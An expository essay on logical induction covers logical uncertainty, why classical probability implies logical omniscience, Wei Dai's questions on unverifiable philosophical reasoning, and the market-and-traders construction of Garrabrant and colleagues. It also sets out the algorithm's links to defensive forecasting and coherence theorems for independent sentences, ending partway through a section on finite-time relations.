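# Logical induction as a model of reasoning without empirical feedback

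## What it means to reason without new observations

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) states a criterion for such probabilities and gives an algorithm that meets it. The method deals with a kind of ignorance that probability theory and decision theory mostly leave out, in which a person knows every relevant fact but not what follows from them. Mathematicians work in that condition all the time. Many philosophical questions look similar, since they seem to need more thought rather than more data. This raises the question of whether a theory of good guessing in mathematics is also, at least in part, a theory of good reasoning about anything people have to work out by thinking.

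### Empirical and logical uncertainty

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate two kinds of uncertainty with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs but is unsure what it will output. In one case, the input depends on a coin toss the observer did not see. Reasoning alone cannot reveal how the coin fell, so someone has to look. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then gives the new probabilities. In the other case, nothing is hidden, and the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. The observer has never calculated that digit but could do so by hand, given enough time, without any new observation.

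Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, while uncertainty about the digit is logical. The digit follows from what the observer already knows, so she needs more computation rather than a new observation. Most practical problems involve both kinds of uncertainty.

People already handle logical uncertainty fairly well. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) considers the 10^100th digit of pi, which nobody has the computing power to find, and observes that a sensible person gives each possible digit a probability of about one in ten. This is a little odd, since the digit is a fixed mathematical fact and nobody has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi. Yuan also considers a very large number N that nobody has tested for divisors. A reasonable probability that N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Conjectures are harder to assign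 probabilities to. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gap between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they had no rule for how far to raise it.

### Why ordinary probability has no room for it

Probability theory does not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about a digit of pi she has not yet computed. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds wherever A does. Let A be "1+1=2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". In classical logic, every statement implies any true statement. So if B is true, 1+1=2 implies B, and the reasoner must be at least as sure of B as she is that 1+1=2. If B is false, the same argument makes "the digit is not a 7" certain and gives B probability 0. Either way, the law rules out the sensible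 answer, which is one in ten.

Yuan describes the general problem, which is that a coherent reasoner must be certain of every logical truth, a requirement called logical omniscience. A probability assignment is coherent if it gives probability 1 to trivial truths, gives logically equivalent statements the same probability, and satisfies Pr(A) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(A and not B). Given the axioms, every provable statement is equivalent to a trivial truth, so it must also get probability 1.

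By a theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, the coherent assignments that are certain of the axioms correspond exactly to probability distributions over the models of those axioms, meaning the mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold. A given digit of pi is the same in every model, so a coherent reasoner has no doubt about it. She can doubt only the independent sentences, which are true in some models and false in others, and which the axioms neither prove nor refute. Ordinary probability therefore allows uncertainty about questions that no proof will ever settle but not about questions that a proof will settle, which is nearly the opposite of what a working mathematician needs.

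The main reason to keep the requirement is an argument about betting. If someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets like this, each acceptable to the reasoner but together guaranteeing her a loss, is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books around the 1930s to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

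Applied to logic, the argument is too demanding, because a reasoner would have to know all of logic to be safe from every bookmaker. Suppose the digit is a 7, and the reasoner, who gives this a probability of one in ten, sells for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. A bookmaker who has done the calculation buys the ticket and gains 90 cents. His gain was certain from the start, because the digit could not have been anything else. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit this observation to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who argued in 1990 that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Eells and, before him, Ian Hacking therefore wanted a weaker test. Logical induction provides one by protecting the reasoner only against betting strategies that a computer can work out reasonably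 fast.

### Where the answers come from

An a priori question is one to be answered by thinking, without new observations. Examples include what a particular digit of pi is and whether numbers exist. A calculation can correct someone who gets the digit wrong, but there is no agreed way to correct someone who is wrong about whether numbers exist.

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. If she keeps a record, she can discover that it rains on half the days she rates at 30%, and correct her forecasts. Someone who guesses digits of pi can also keep a record, checking each guess by calculation. Harder mathematical claims have to be checked by proof, which sometimes comes centuries later. A philosopher who concludes after long thought that numbers do not exist may never find out whether she is right. Counterarguments may change her mind, but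 she has no later observation to check her conclusion against, as the forecaster does.

As a first approximation, observation settles the questions of empirical science, proof settles those of mathematics, and nothing settles those of philosophy. Each field has exceptions. Science includes claims about events too distant for any instrument to observe. Some mathematical sentences are independent, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them, and someone working on an open conjecture usually cannot tell in advance whether it is one of these. Some philosophical questions become scientific or mathematical once someone states them precisely enough.

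Reasoning without observations is different from reasoning without feedback. A logical inductor, which is any reasoner that satisfies the criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues, makes no observations, but it receives a growing list of proved statements. This list reveals its mistakes much as the weather reveals a forecaster's. Any guarantee about its performance may depend on that list, and a philosopher has nothing equivalent.

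The same confusion affects judgements of how hard philosophy is. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives as a reason for optimism that philosophy is a priori, so it needs no contact with the physical world and could move quickly. That is a fair point about speed, but it also means that there are no experimental results to show when philosophy has gone wrong.

### The problem before 2016

In their 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues trace the study of logical uncertainty back to Jacob Bernoulli and to George Boole, who set out in 1854 to unify logic and probability. They note that the statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem of logical omniscience by 1950 and proposed a looser form of coherence that a limited reasoner could satisfy. In 1964 Gaifman defined coherence for probabilities attached to sentences of logic, and the 2016 paper uses his definition. Gaifman also required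 that belief in a general claim, "for every x, P(x)", approach certainty as the reasoner confirms all its instances.

In 1967, Leonard Savage wanted probability theory to take account of the effort that thinking takes. He also held that a reasoner with no better information should judge a claim by how often similar claims are true, so the probability that a remote digit of pi has a particular value would be one in ten. The same year, Hacking suggested holding a reasoner to an implication only once she has proved it. This removes the absurdity about 1+1=2, but it gives no guidance on what to believe before she has a proof, which is the only time she needs a probability.

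The mathematician George Pólya studied how mathematicians form their hunches. One of his patterns, as the philosopher David Corfield relates it in the discussion under Yuan's post, is that if A is analogous to B and A turns out to be true, B becomes more likely. In Corfield's example, someone has derived a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, in terms of the height h and the radii R and r of the two circular ends. She is about 50% sure of it. A friend points out that with h = 0 the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but she has now learned that her formula agrees with it. The formula must pass this test if it is right, so the probability that it is right and passes is 0.5. Corfield puts the probability that it is wrong and passes anyway at 0.1. By Bayes' theorem, her new confidence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

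The result matches what a mathematician would feel, but the calculation has two weaknesses. First, the figure of 0.1 comes only from the reasoner's judgement, and replacing it with 0.25 lowers the answer to 67%. Second, the formula's value at h = 0 follows from algebra, so a coherent reasoner would have been certain of it all along. Corfield can apply Bayes' theorem here only by giving a logical fact a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which probability theory does not allow.

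In 1980, Clark Glymour raised a version of this puzzle in science, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it. By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is already certain cannot raise the probability of anything, yet physicists took the anomaly as strong support for the theory. On one reading, they became more confident because they learned a logical fact, that the theory implied the anomaly.

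Nobody could say what a solution to logical uncertainty would look like, so researchers usually listed properties that a good reasoner ought to have and looked for conflicts among them. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen, including that a computer should be able to carry out the method, that beliefs should become coherent in the long run, and that a reasoner should not become certain without proof. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can approach beliefs that are free of unproved certainties, coherent in even a weak sense, and responsive to confirmed instances in the way Gaifman wanted. An attractive proposal that Marcus Hutter and colleagues published the same year failed for this reason.

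Garrabrant and colleagues built only two of the seventeen properties into their criterion, computability and resistance to fast betting strategies. They derived ten more from it and gave up Gaifman's property. They concede that some of the twelve hold only in the long run, with errors that may shrink slowly.

Several items on the list assume that questions eventually get answered. Calibration, for instance, means that claims given a probability of 30% turn out to be true about 30% of the time, which nobody can check if the claims are never settled. Other items, such as the one about unproved certainties, also apply to independent sentences, which can be neither proved nor disproved.

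### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has done much to shape the recent form of the wider question about reasoning whose conclusions nobody can check. He has written about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it works, since at least July 2010, the date of a post of his in LessWrong's *Meta-Philosophy* index. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he explains how he came to the subject. He began with the philosophy of science and thought that probability theory answered its main problem. Asking where probability theory comes from led him to decision theory. Decision theory seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, and he could find no comparable account of what they were doing or why anyone should trust it. He worries that a powerful AI, or a civilisation that relies on one, could do enormous damage by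 acting on mistaken philosophy.

Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, calls philosophy "the opposite of math" in one respect. A proof can end a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws, but there may be no number of rounds that always settles a philosophical one. He compares philosophy to a theoretical computer, due to Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can rewrite its earlier output. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops rewriting and leaves a correct answer, but an observer can never tell whether the current answer is final. This comparison is favorable to philosophy because it assumes that the process eventually reaches the truth.

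Dai made the point about checking more directly in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators at the time drew hands with six fingers, and anybody could see the mistake, so developers got quick feedback. Bad philosophy is much harder to recognise. One reader asked him whether people can tell good philosophy from bad but have few good examples, or whether they have no clear idea of what good philosophy is. Dai replied that he was unsure and gave some credence to each. In a January 2026 comment on the essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he still named slow and expensive feedback as an obstacle, along with the "lack of ultimate trustworthy grounding".

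A reader of the 2023 post argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that good philosophy needs such contact too. He expected that building a company would clear up more of his philosophical confusion than thinking in isolation would. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and requested examples of people who had managed it.

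Dai asks what makes philosophical reasoning good when nobody can check its conclusions. In the discussion under the 2019 post, he said he hoped for an understanding of what people do when they do philosophy that is at least as good as the present understanding of what they do in mathematics or science.

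## How a logical inductor is defined and built

Wei Dai's question is about reasoners who never find out whether they were right. Garrabrant and colleagues address an easier case, in which a reasoner learns some of the answers, often late, and has to assign probabilities to the rest in the meantime. They define success with a betting game, and the guarantees for logical inductors all depend on its rules.

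### Prices and the list of theorems

Each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is her price for its share. If she gives a sentence probability 0.75, she has to buy or sell shares in it for 75 cents whenever anyone asks. A market is a sequence of price lists, one for each day of thinking time, in which every price is a fraction between 0 and 1 that a computer can work out.

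Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner at a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. On day n she writes her beliefs in column n, perhaps with a computer's help. Writing them down separates what she already believes from what she could work out. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long sum of ones is even.

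Feedback comes from a deductive process, which is a list of sentences that may grow each day, like a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the paper's standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. Sentences independent of these axioms never appear on the list, and neither do their negations. The definition requires only that the list be finite on each day, that it never shrink, and that a computer be able to generate it. The entries need not be theorems, but every entry counts as true in the game.

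### Plausible worlds

The game uses worlds to value shares in sentences that the list has not yet settled. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if its assignments are consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and make every sentence on that day's list true.

If two sentences A and B have no visible logical structure in common, the plausible worlds include all four combinations of their truth values before either appears in any sentence on the list. If "A or B" is then listed, the worlds in which both are false drop out. If "not both A and B" is listed later, the worlds in which both are true also drop out, leaving only worlds in which exactly one of the two is true.

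A world can make the 87,653rd digit of pi both a 7 and an 8 and still be plausible, as long as nothing on the list rules this out yet. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this weak requirement because a program can check it. When the list and the number of sentences are finite, the program can try every combination of truth values. No program can tell in general which worlds agree with all the consequences of the axioms of arithmetic, since that would require knowing every theorem.

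### Traders

A trader is a strategy that produces an order to buy and sell shares each day. The order can depend on all the prices so far, including those of the same day. In one of the paper's examples, the market prices "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. This costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the list has settled the first two sentences, the four shares bought are worth $4 and the three sold are worth nothing. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the trader is $1.53 ahead. If it is true, the trader owes $1 on the share it sold and is 53 cents ahead.

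Some traders profit without estimating which sentences are true. One strategy compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, "it is not the case that it is not the case that...", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades equals the difference in price. If the sentence costs 40 cents and its double negation 45, the strategy buys 0.05 of a share of the sentence and sells 0.05 of a share of the double negation. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, which leaves a quarter of a cent of profit. The strategy would work equally well on sentences about prime numbers or infinite sets.

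The rules limit traders in two ways. First, a trader must compute its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. This is a rough standard for what a computer can do reasonably fast. Second, the size of the order must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the order. A trader builds its orders from prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing in a way that rules out division by zero.

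### What counts as exploiting the market

Exploitation means, roughly, that a trader can win without limit while risking only a limited amount. To make this exact, let T₁, T₂ and so on be the trader's trades on successive days, each one recording both the shares and the cash that changed hands. Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the worth of everything the trader holds after day n if W is the true world, so that each share counts as a dollar or as nothing. The trader exploits the market if the set

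{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, W is any world plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not bounded above.

A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, taken over every day and every world still plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The lower bound, say minus $5, means the trader has only ever risked a limited amount, while its possible winnings have no limit.

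In the paper's main example, the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the sentence appears on the list on day 11.

| End of day | Shares held | Cash spent | Worst plausible worth | Best plausible worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | −$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 11 | 11 | $5.50 | +$5.50 | +$5.50 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |

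Through day 10, there are plausible worlds in which 1+1=2 is false and the shares are worthless, so the trader could be down by as much as $5. From day 11 on, those worlds are no longer plausible. Every share is then certain to be worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day for as long as the market keeps the price the same. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without bound while its possible loss never exceeds $5.

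The limit on losses matters because some strategies win repeatedly by taking ever larger risks. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who buys ten shares of a sentence at a low price and sells them at a higher one, then does the same with a hundred shares, then a thousand. The trader profits on each batch, but while he holds it, there are plausible worlds in which it is worthless, and the possible loss grows with every round. He therefore does not exploit the market, although a trader who repeated the trade with a single share each time would.

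A trader can also exploit a market by buying shares that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but do not prove or refute either sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" appears on the list, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market allows the same purchase every day, the trader exploits it, even though neither A nor B ever appears on the list. This is because the definition values the trader's shares by their worth in plausible worlds, whether or not they have paid out.

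A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor. The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that there is a computable logical inductor for every deductive process.

### A sentence about its own price

The theorem would fail without the rule that traders must respond continuously to prices, because a language rich enough to describe the market contains sentences that refer to their own prices. One such sentence, built with a technique that goes back to Kurt Gödel, is "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents."

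If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 60 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, and anyone who sells a share keeps the whole price. A trader who buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise therefore gains at least 50 cents at any price. With a new sentence of this kind each day, the trader could gain without limit, whatever the prices.

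A continuous trader cannot follow that rule. He can only approximate it, for example by buying ten shares at 45 cents or less, selling ten at 55 cents or more, and changing the order evenly in between, so that he buys two shares at 49 cents, does nothing at 50, and sells two at 51. Any continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the market can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the restriction as giving traders only limited precision in reading prices. However steep the strategy, a small enough difference in price barely changes its trades.

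A logical inductor can also price sentences about their own prices. For example, suppose there is one sentence for each day n, which is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. The price gets so close to 80 cents that no polynomial-time trader can tell which side it is on, and the proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%.

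*Logical Induction* illustrates how an inductor treats claims about its own probabilities with the example of a person whose friend owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks her how likely this claim is to be true: "At ten tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." Becoming sure that the claim is true would raise her probability above 80% and make the claim false, while becoming sure that it is false would make it true. She can only settle close to 80%, without knowing whether the scanner will read above or below that.

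### The algorithm

The paper's algorithm combines three smaller programs. Budgeter limits each trader's losses, TradingFirm merges all the traders into one, and MarketMaker sets prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing.

MarketMaker takes one trader's strategy for the day and looks for prices that leave it nothing to gain. This is easy with a single sentence. If the strategy buys at low prices and sells at high ones, MarketMaker chooses a price in between at which the strategy makes no trade. If the strategy buys at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at $1, where no buyer can profit. If the strategy sells at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at zero. Against the trader who buys "1+1=2" every day, it would therefore move the price up towards $1.

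With many sentences, the order for one can depend on the prices of all the others, so MarketMaker cannot deal with them one at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting prices. Take any set of prices, add to each price the number of shares that the strategy would buy of that sentence (or subtract the number it would sell), and cut off the result at 0 and 1. The new price of a sentence φ is therefore

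max(0, min(1, old price of φ + shares of φ ordered at the old prices)).

Because the strategy is continuous, so is this rule. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is at least one set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, if the strategy buys shares of a sentence, the price must already be 1, because otherwise the rule would have raised it. Similarly, if the strategy sells shares, the price must already be 0. The strategy therefore buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it makes no profit in any world.

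Brouwer's theorem guarantees that these prices exist but gives no method for finding them, and they may not be fractions. MarketMaker therefore tries one set of fractional prices after another until it finds one at which the trade on day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and so on. These limits add up to no more than a dollar, so no trader can gain more than a dollar in total by trading against MarketMaker.

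MarketMaker can play against only one trader, but there are infinitely many to guard against, so the construction also uses Budgeter and TradingFirm. Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and ensures that the trader never loses more than b in any plausible world. If an order could lose more than the trader has left, Budgeter shrinks it. For example, a trader with $1 left in some plausible world, whose next order would lose $4 in that world, may place only a quarter of the order. If a trader's own trades have already brought its worth down to minus b in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter stops the trader permanently. In the example of the 50-cent shares, the buyer's lowest worth was minus $5, on day 10. With a budget of $5 he would have had to stop the day before the announcement, but with a budget of $6 he could have continued indefinitely.

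Nobody can know in advance how large a budget a good strategy will need, so TradingFirm includes a copy of every trader for each whole-number budget. It lists the traders by pairing every possible computer program with every polynomial time limit, so every polynomial-time trader appears at least once. It ignores any program that does not produce a valid strategy within its limit. On day n, TradingFirm uses only the first n traders. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so trader 3 with a budget of $6 trades at 1/512 of its usual size.

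With these weights, the firm can lose at most $2. That is the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which the firm would lose if every copy lost its entire budget. If just one copy gains without limit, the firm does too, since it receives a fixed fraction of that copy's winnings and loses at most $2 on the others. So if any polynomial-time trader exploits a market, TradingFirm does too.

The full algorithm runs TradingFirm each day on the prices so far and gives the resulting order to MarketMaker, which sets the day's prices. If some polynomial-time trader exploited these prices, TradingFirm would exploit them too. But MarketMaker sets the prices so that TradingFirm can never gain more than a dollar, so no such trader exists, and the market is a logical inductor.

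### Where the learning happens

MarketMaker sets prices only in response to orders. The list of theorems affects those prices only through Budgeter, which uses it to determine which worlds are plausible and therefore how much each trader may still risk.

A simplified case with two traders and exact prices shows how this produces learning. Suppose one trader buys a share of "1+1=3" every day, another sells one every day, and the list has contained the refutation from the start. The buyer comes earlier in the enumeration, so it has more weight. At first its order pushes the price to $1, and it loses a dollar on each share. As its copies with budgets of $1, $2 and $3 drop out one by one, its combined order halves each time. The seller loses nothing, since the shares it sells are worthless, so after a few days its order outweighs the buyer's and the price falls to zero. The price stays there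 because selling a refuted sentence at that price carries no risk.

If the list never settled the sentence, the seller's copies would drop out too. At a price near zero, every share the seller sold would cost it a dollar in the worlds where the sentence is true, and those worlds would remain plausible. The announcements on the list allow one side to keep trading while the other runs out of money.

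Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the algorithm needs little information, just a supply of possible patterns and a source of announced facts. If someone numbers the basic sentences of arithmetic and gives the algorithm only announcements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", it still arrives at accurate probabilities for arithmetical claims. The basic facts do not have to be mathematical. If the announcements described the pixels of a webcam picture frame by frame, the algorithm would learn to predict the picture.

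The idea of pooling many simple strategies comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal method of prediction that combines the forecasts of all possible computer programs. Each program in Solomonoff's method has to predict everything that happens, whereas a trader does not have to predict anything. For example, the trader that compares a sentence with its double negation contributes only that one piece of logical knowledge.

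TradingFirm can list the traders in any order, because the proof works for any computable list that includes every trader. The order still has a large effect on the prices on any given day. Moving a trader from tenth place to thirtieth cuts its weight by a factor of about a million. The prices also depend on the order in which MarketMaker tries out fractions, because it stops at the first set of prices that is good enough. Two runs of the algorithm with the same theorems but different lists can therefore give quite different probabilities on the same day, and both satisfy the criterion. The criterion does not govern the speed of convergence, so it does not limit how long the effect of a bad list lasts.

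### Comparison with the Dutch book criterion

The classical criterion rules out every Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as a weaker version, of the kind Hacking and Eells wanted. It is weaker mainly because the reasoner has to withstand only bookmakers who can compute their bets in polynomial time.

A reasoner can also lose any finite amount without violating the criterion. For example, she can lose 90 cents a thousand times to a bookmaker who has calculated digits of pi. To exploit her, he would need a fast method that kept finding such wins forever while his possible losses stayed below a fixed limit. The criterion therefore constrains her probabilities over the whole sequence of days, but not on any single day.

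The criterion is stricter than the classical one in one respect. A Dutch book has to produce a profit in every possible case, whereas a trader can exploit a market without being certain of winning anything. He exploits it if his losses are limited in all plausible worlds and his possible winnings have no limit in some of them. A logical inductor must therefore avoid not only sure losses but also offering bets with limited risk and unlimited possible gain. This second requirement lets the criterion constrain sentences that never reach the list.

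The algorithm eventually does more computation each day than any single trader it guards against. To set its prices on day n, it runs the first n traders, which include traders with longer and longer time limits as n grows. The theorem shows that a reasoner with enough computing power can avoid exploitation by traders with less.

### Ancestors in the theory of forecasting

Statisticians had already found that a forecaster can protect herself against a gambler by choosing her probabilities after she knows his strategy. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) traces the idea of prediction as a game to Abraham Wald in 1945, and credits Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra with starting the calibration research that revived it in the 1990s. The closest relative of MarketMaker is in *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005), which describes a game with three players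 called Skeptic, Forecaster and Reality.

In each round, Skeptic announces how much he would bet for or against an event at each possible forecast, and his bet must vary continuously with the forecast. Forecaster then states a probability for the event, and Reality reveals whether it happened. Vovk and colleagues proved that Forecaster can play so that Skeptic's capital never grows, whatever Reality does. If there is a probability at which Skeptic would not bet, Forecaster chooses it. If Skeptic would always bet on the event, Forecaster chooses 1, and if he would always bet against it, she chooses 0. MarketMaker uses the same three cases to price a single sentence.

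The 2005 paper also covers a case similar to the sentence about its own price. The statistician Philip Dawid had described a sequence of events in which each event happens exactly when its forecast is below one half. No forecaster can be calibrated on this sequence if the test separates forecasts just below one half from those just above. Vovk and colleagues' forecasts approach one half, and an observer who reads them with limited precision cannot detect any miscalibration.

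The value of such a guarantee depends on the tests that the forecaster has to pass. Perdomo and Recht show that if she only has to make her average forecast match the proportion of events that happen, she can forecast 0 in the first round and then repeat the last outcome. After 1,000 rounds her average is within 0.001 of the true proportion, although she has learned nothing about the future. More demanding tests lead to more sensible forecasts. Vovk and colleagues made Skeptic test calibration near every possible probability and ran the resulting method on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard rule based on the proportion of heads so far. Logical induction uses a much wider set of tests, which includes every betting strategy that runs in polynomial time.

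*Predictions as statements and decisions* traces defensive forecasting to a lemma of the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which produces ideal forecasts for any given test of randomness, and credits Akimichi Takemura with the first version for games, in 2004. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the 2005 result from single yes-or-no events to outcomes made up of many numbers, which is closer to pricing many sentences at once. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, allowed for experts whose advice depends on the very forecast they are advising on, much as traders react to the prices of the day. Like the traders, these experts have to react continuously. Against gamblers who react abruptly, Forecaster chooses her forecast partly at random. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derived this defence from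 the continuous one by smoothing out the gambler's bets.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their result as an extension of a learning algorithm based on prediction markets, which Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock published in 2012. The extension covers every sentence of a formal language. In Vovk, Takemura and Shafer's game, Reality reveals the outcome of each round before the next begins, so everyone always knows how much Skeptic has won. Logical induction does not require this. The answer to a question may arrive a thousand days after the bet, or never, and until it arrives the traders' winnings can only be calculated separately for each plausible world.

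## Theorems about questions that no proof ever settles

Some theorems about logical inductors concern questions whose answers eventually reach the list. By provability induction, for example, if a polynomial-time program can write out a series of theorems, an inductor learns to price them near $1 before their proofs arrive. The calibration theorems say that, in the long run, its prices match how often sentences turn out to be true. Both results compare prices with answers that the inductor eventually receives, but an independent sentence never gets an answer. One example is the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that its axioms don't lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove this claim if they are consistent, and cannot refute it as long as everything they prove is true. An inductor that receives only theorems of Peano arithmetic will never find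 out whether it priced this sentence well. Garrabrant and colleagues can still prove a good deal about the price, because traders can also exploit prices that fit badly with each other or with the inductor's later prices.

### Profit from shares that never pay out

A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents is at least $5 ahead once the list contains "A or B", even though the axioms never settle either sentence. To stop him from repeating the trade forever, the market has to raise its prices until A and B together cost about $1. It can do this with A at 45 cents and B at 55, or with A at 5 cents and B at 95. The trader isn't betting on which sentence is true, so his trades don't affect how the market splits the $1 between them.

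Prices that add up to more than $1 may also be acceptable, because A and B could both be true. If the prices are 60 and 70 cents, a trader who sells ten shares of each receives $13 but owes $20 in the worlds where both are true. If the list later adds "not both A and B", he owes $10 in every plausible world and gains $3. The two prices must then approach a total of $1.

The feedback in these examples is about how A and B are related. The list shows that at least one is true, or that at most one is, but not which. Even that feedback is unnecessary if B is "not A". Exactly one of them is then true in every world, so the two prices have to approach a total of $1 even if the list stays empty.

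### Convergence and coherence in the limit

The price of every sentence, settled or not, approaches a fixed value over time. Suppose the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it whenever the price was high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle. Since he never holds more than one share, his possible loss stays small while his cash grows without limit. He doesn't need to know whether the sentence is true, because he profits only from changes in its price.

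The trader in the formal proof has to react continuously to the price, so it buys and sells gradually. It starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and owns a full share by 40 cents. It starts selling when the price rises above 55 cents and owns nothing by 60 cents.

Convergence means that an inductor's price for each sentence settles toward a limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit is the right price. A reasoner who prices every independent sentence at 50 cents and never changes her mind also converges, although she would violate other theorems about inductors.

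Limit coherence is a condition on all the limiting prices together. They form a probability distribution over the worlds that are consistent with the axioms, each of which gives a complete set of answers to every question in the language. By a result of Gaifman's, this follows from three facts about the limiting prices P∞:

- if the axioms prove A, then P∞(A) = 1;
- if the axioms refute A, then P∞(A) = 0;
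- if the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, then P∞(A or B) = P∞(A) + P∞(B).

Only the last of these applies to independent sentences. Suppose A and B cannot both be true and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents, while "A or B" settles at 60. Once the list has ruled out the worlds where both are true, a trader can buy a share of "A or B" for 60 cents and sell one share each of A and B for a total of 70. Whichever world is true, the share he bought pays what he owes on the two he sold, so he keeps 10 cents, and he can repeat the trade every day.

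Coherence also means that a sentence cannot have a higher limiting price than another sentence it provably implies, even if both remain unsettled. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, then so are the axioms of Peano arithmetic. The limiting price of "set theory is consistent" therefore cannot exceed that of "arithmetic is consistent", even though Peano arithmetic will never prove either claim.

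Limit coherence is a weak achievement by itself. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 already had coherent limits. Any distribution over consistent worlds is coherent, including one that puts nearly all its weight on a single bizarre world. Limit coherence also allows terrible prices at every finite time. An algorithm with coherent limits could price two incompatible claims about a long computation at $1 each until the computation finished, as long as it corrected them afterwards.

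### Relations that hold at finite times

The prices have to fit together earlier than that when the same relation holds again and again. Suppose a polynomial-time program can write out several sequences of sentences, and the axioms prove for every n that exactly one of the nth sentences is true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the prices on day n of the nth sentences then approach a total of 1:

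Pₙ(φₙ¹) + Pₙ(φₙ²) + … + Pₙ(φₙᵏ) → 1

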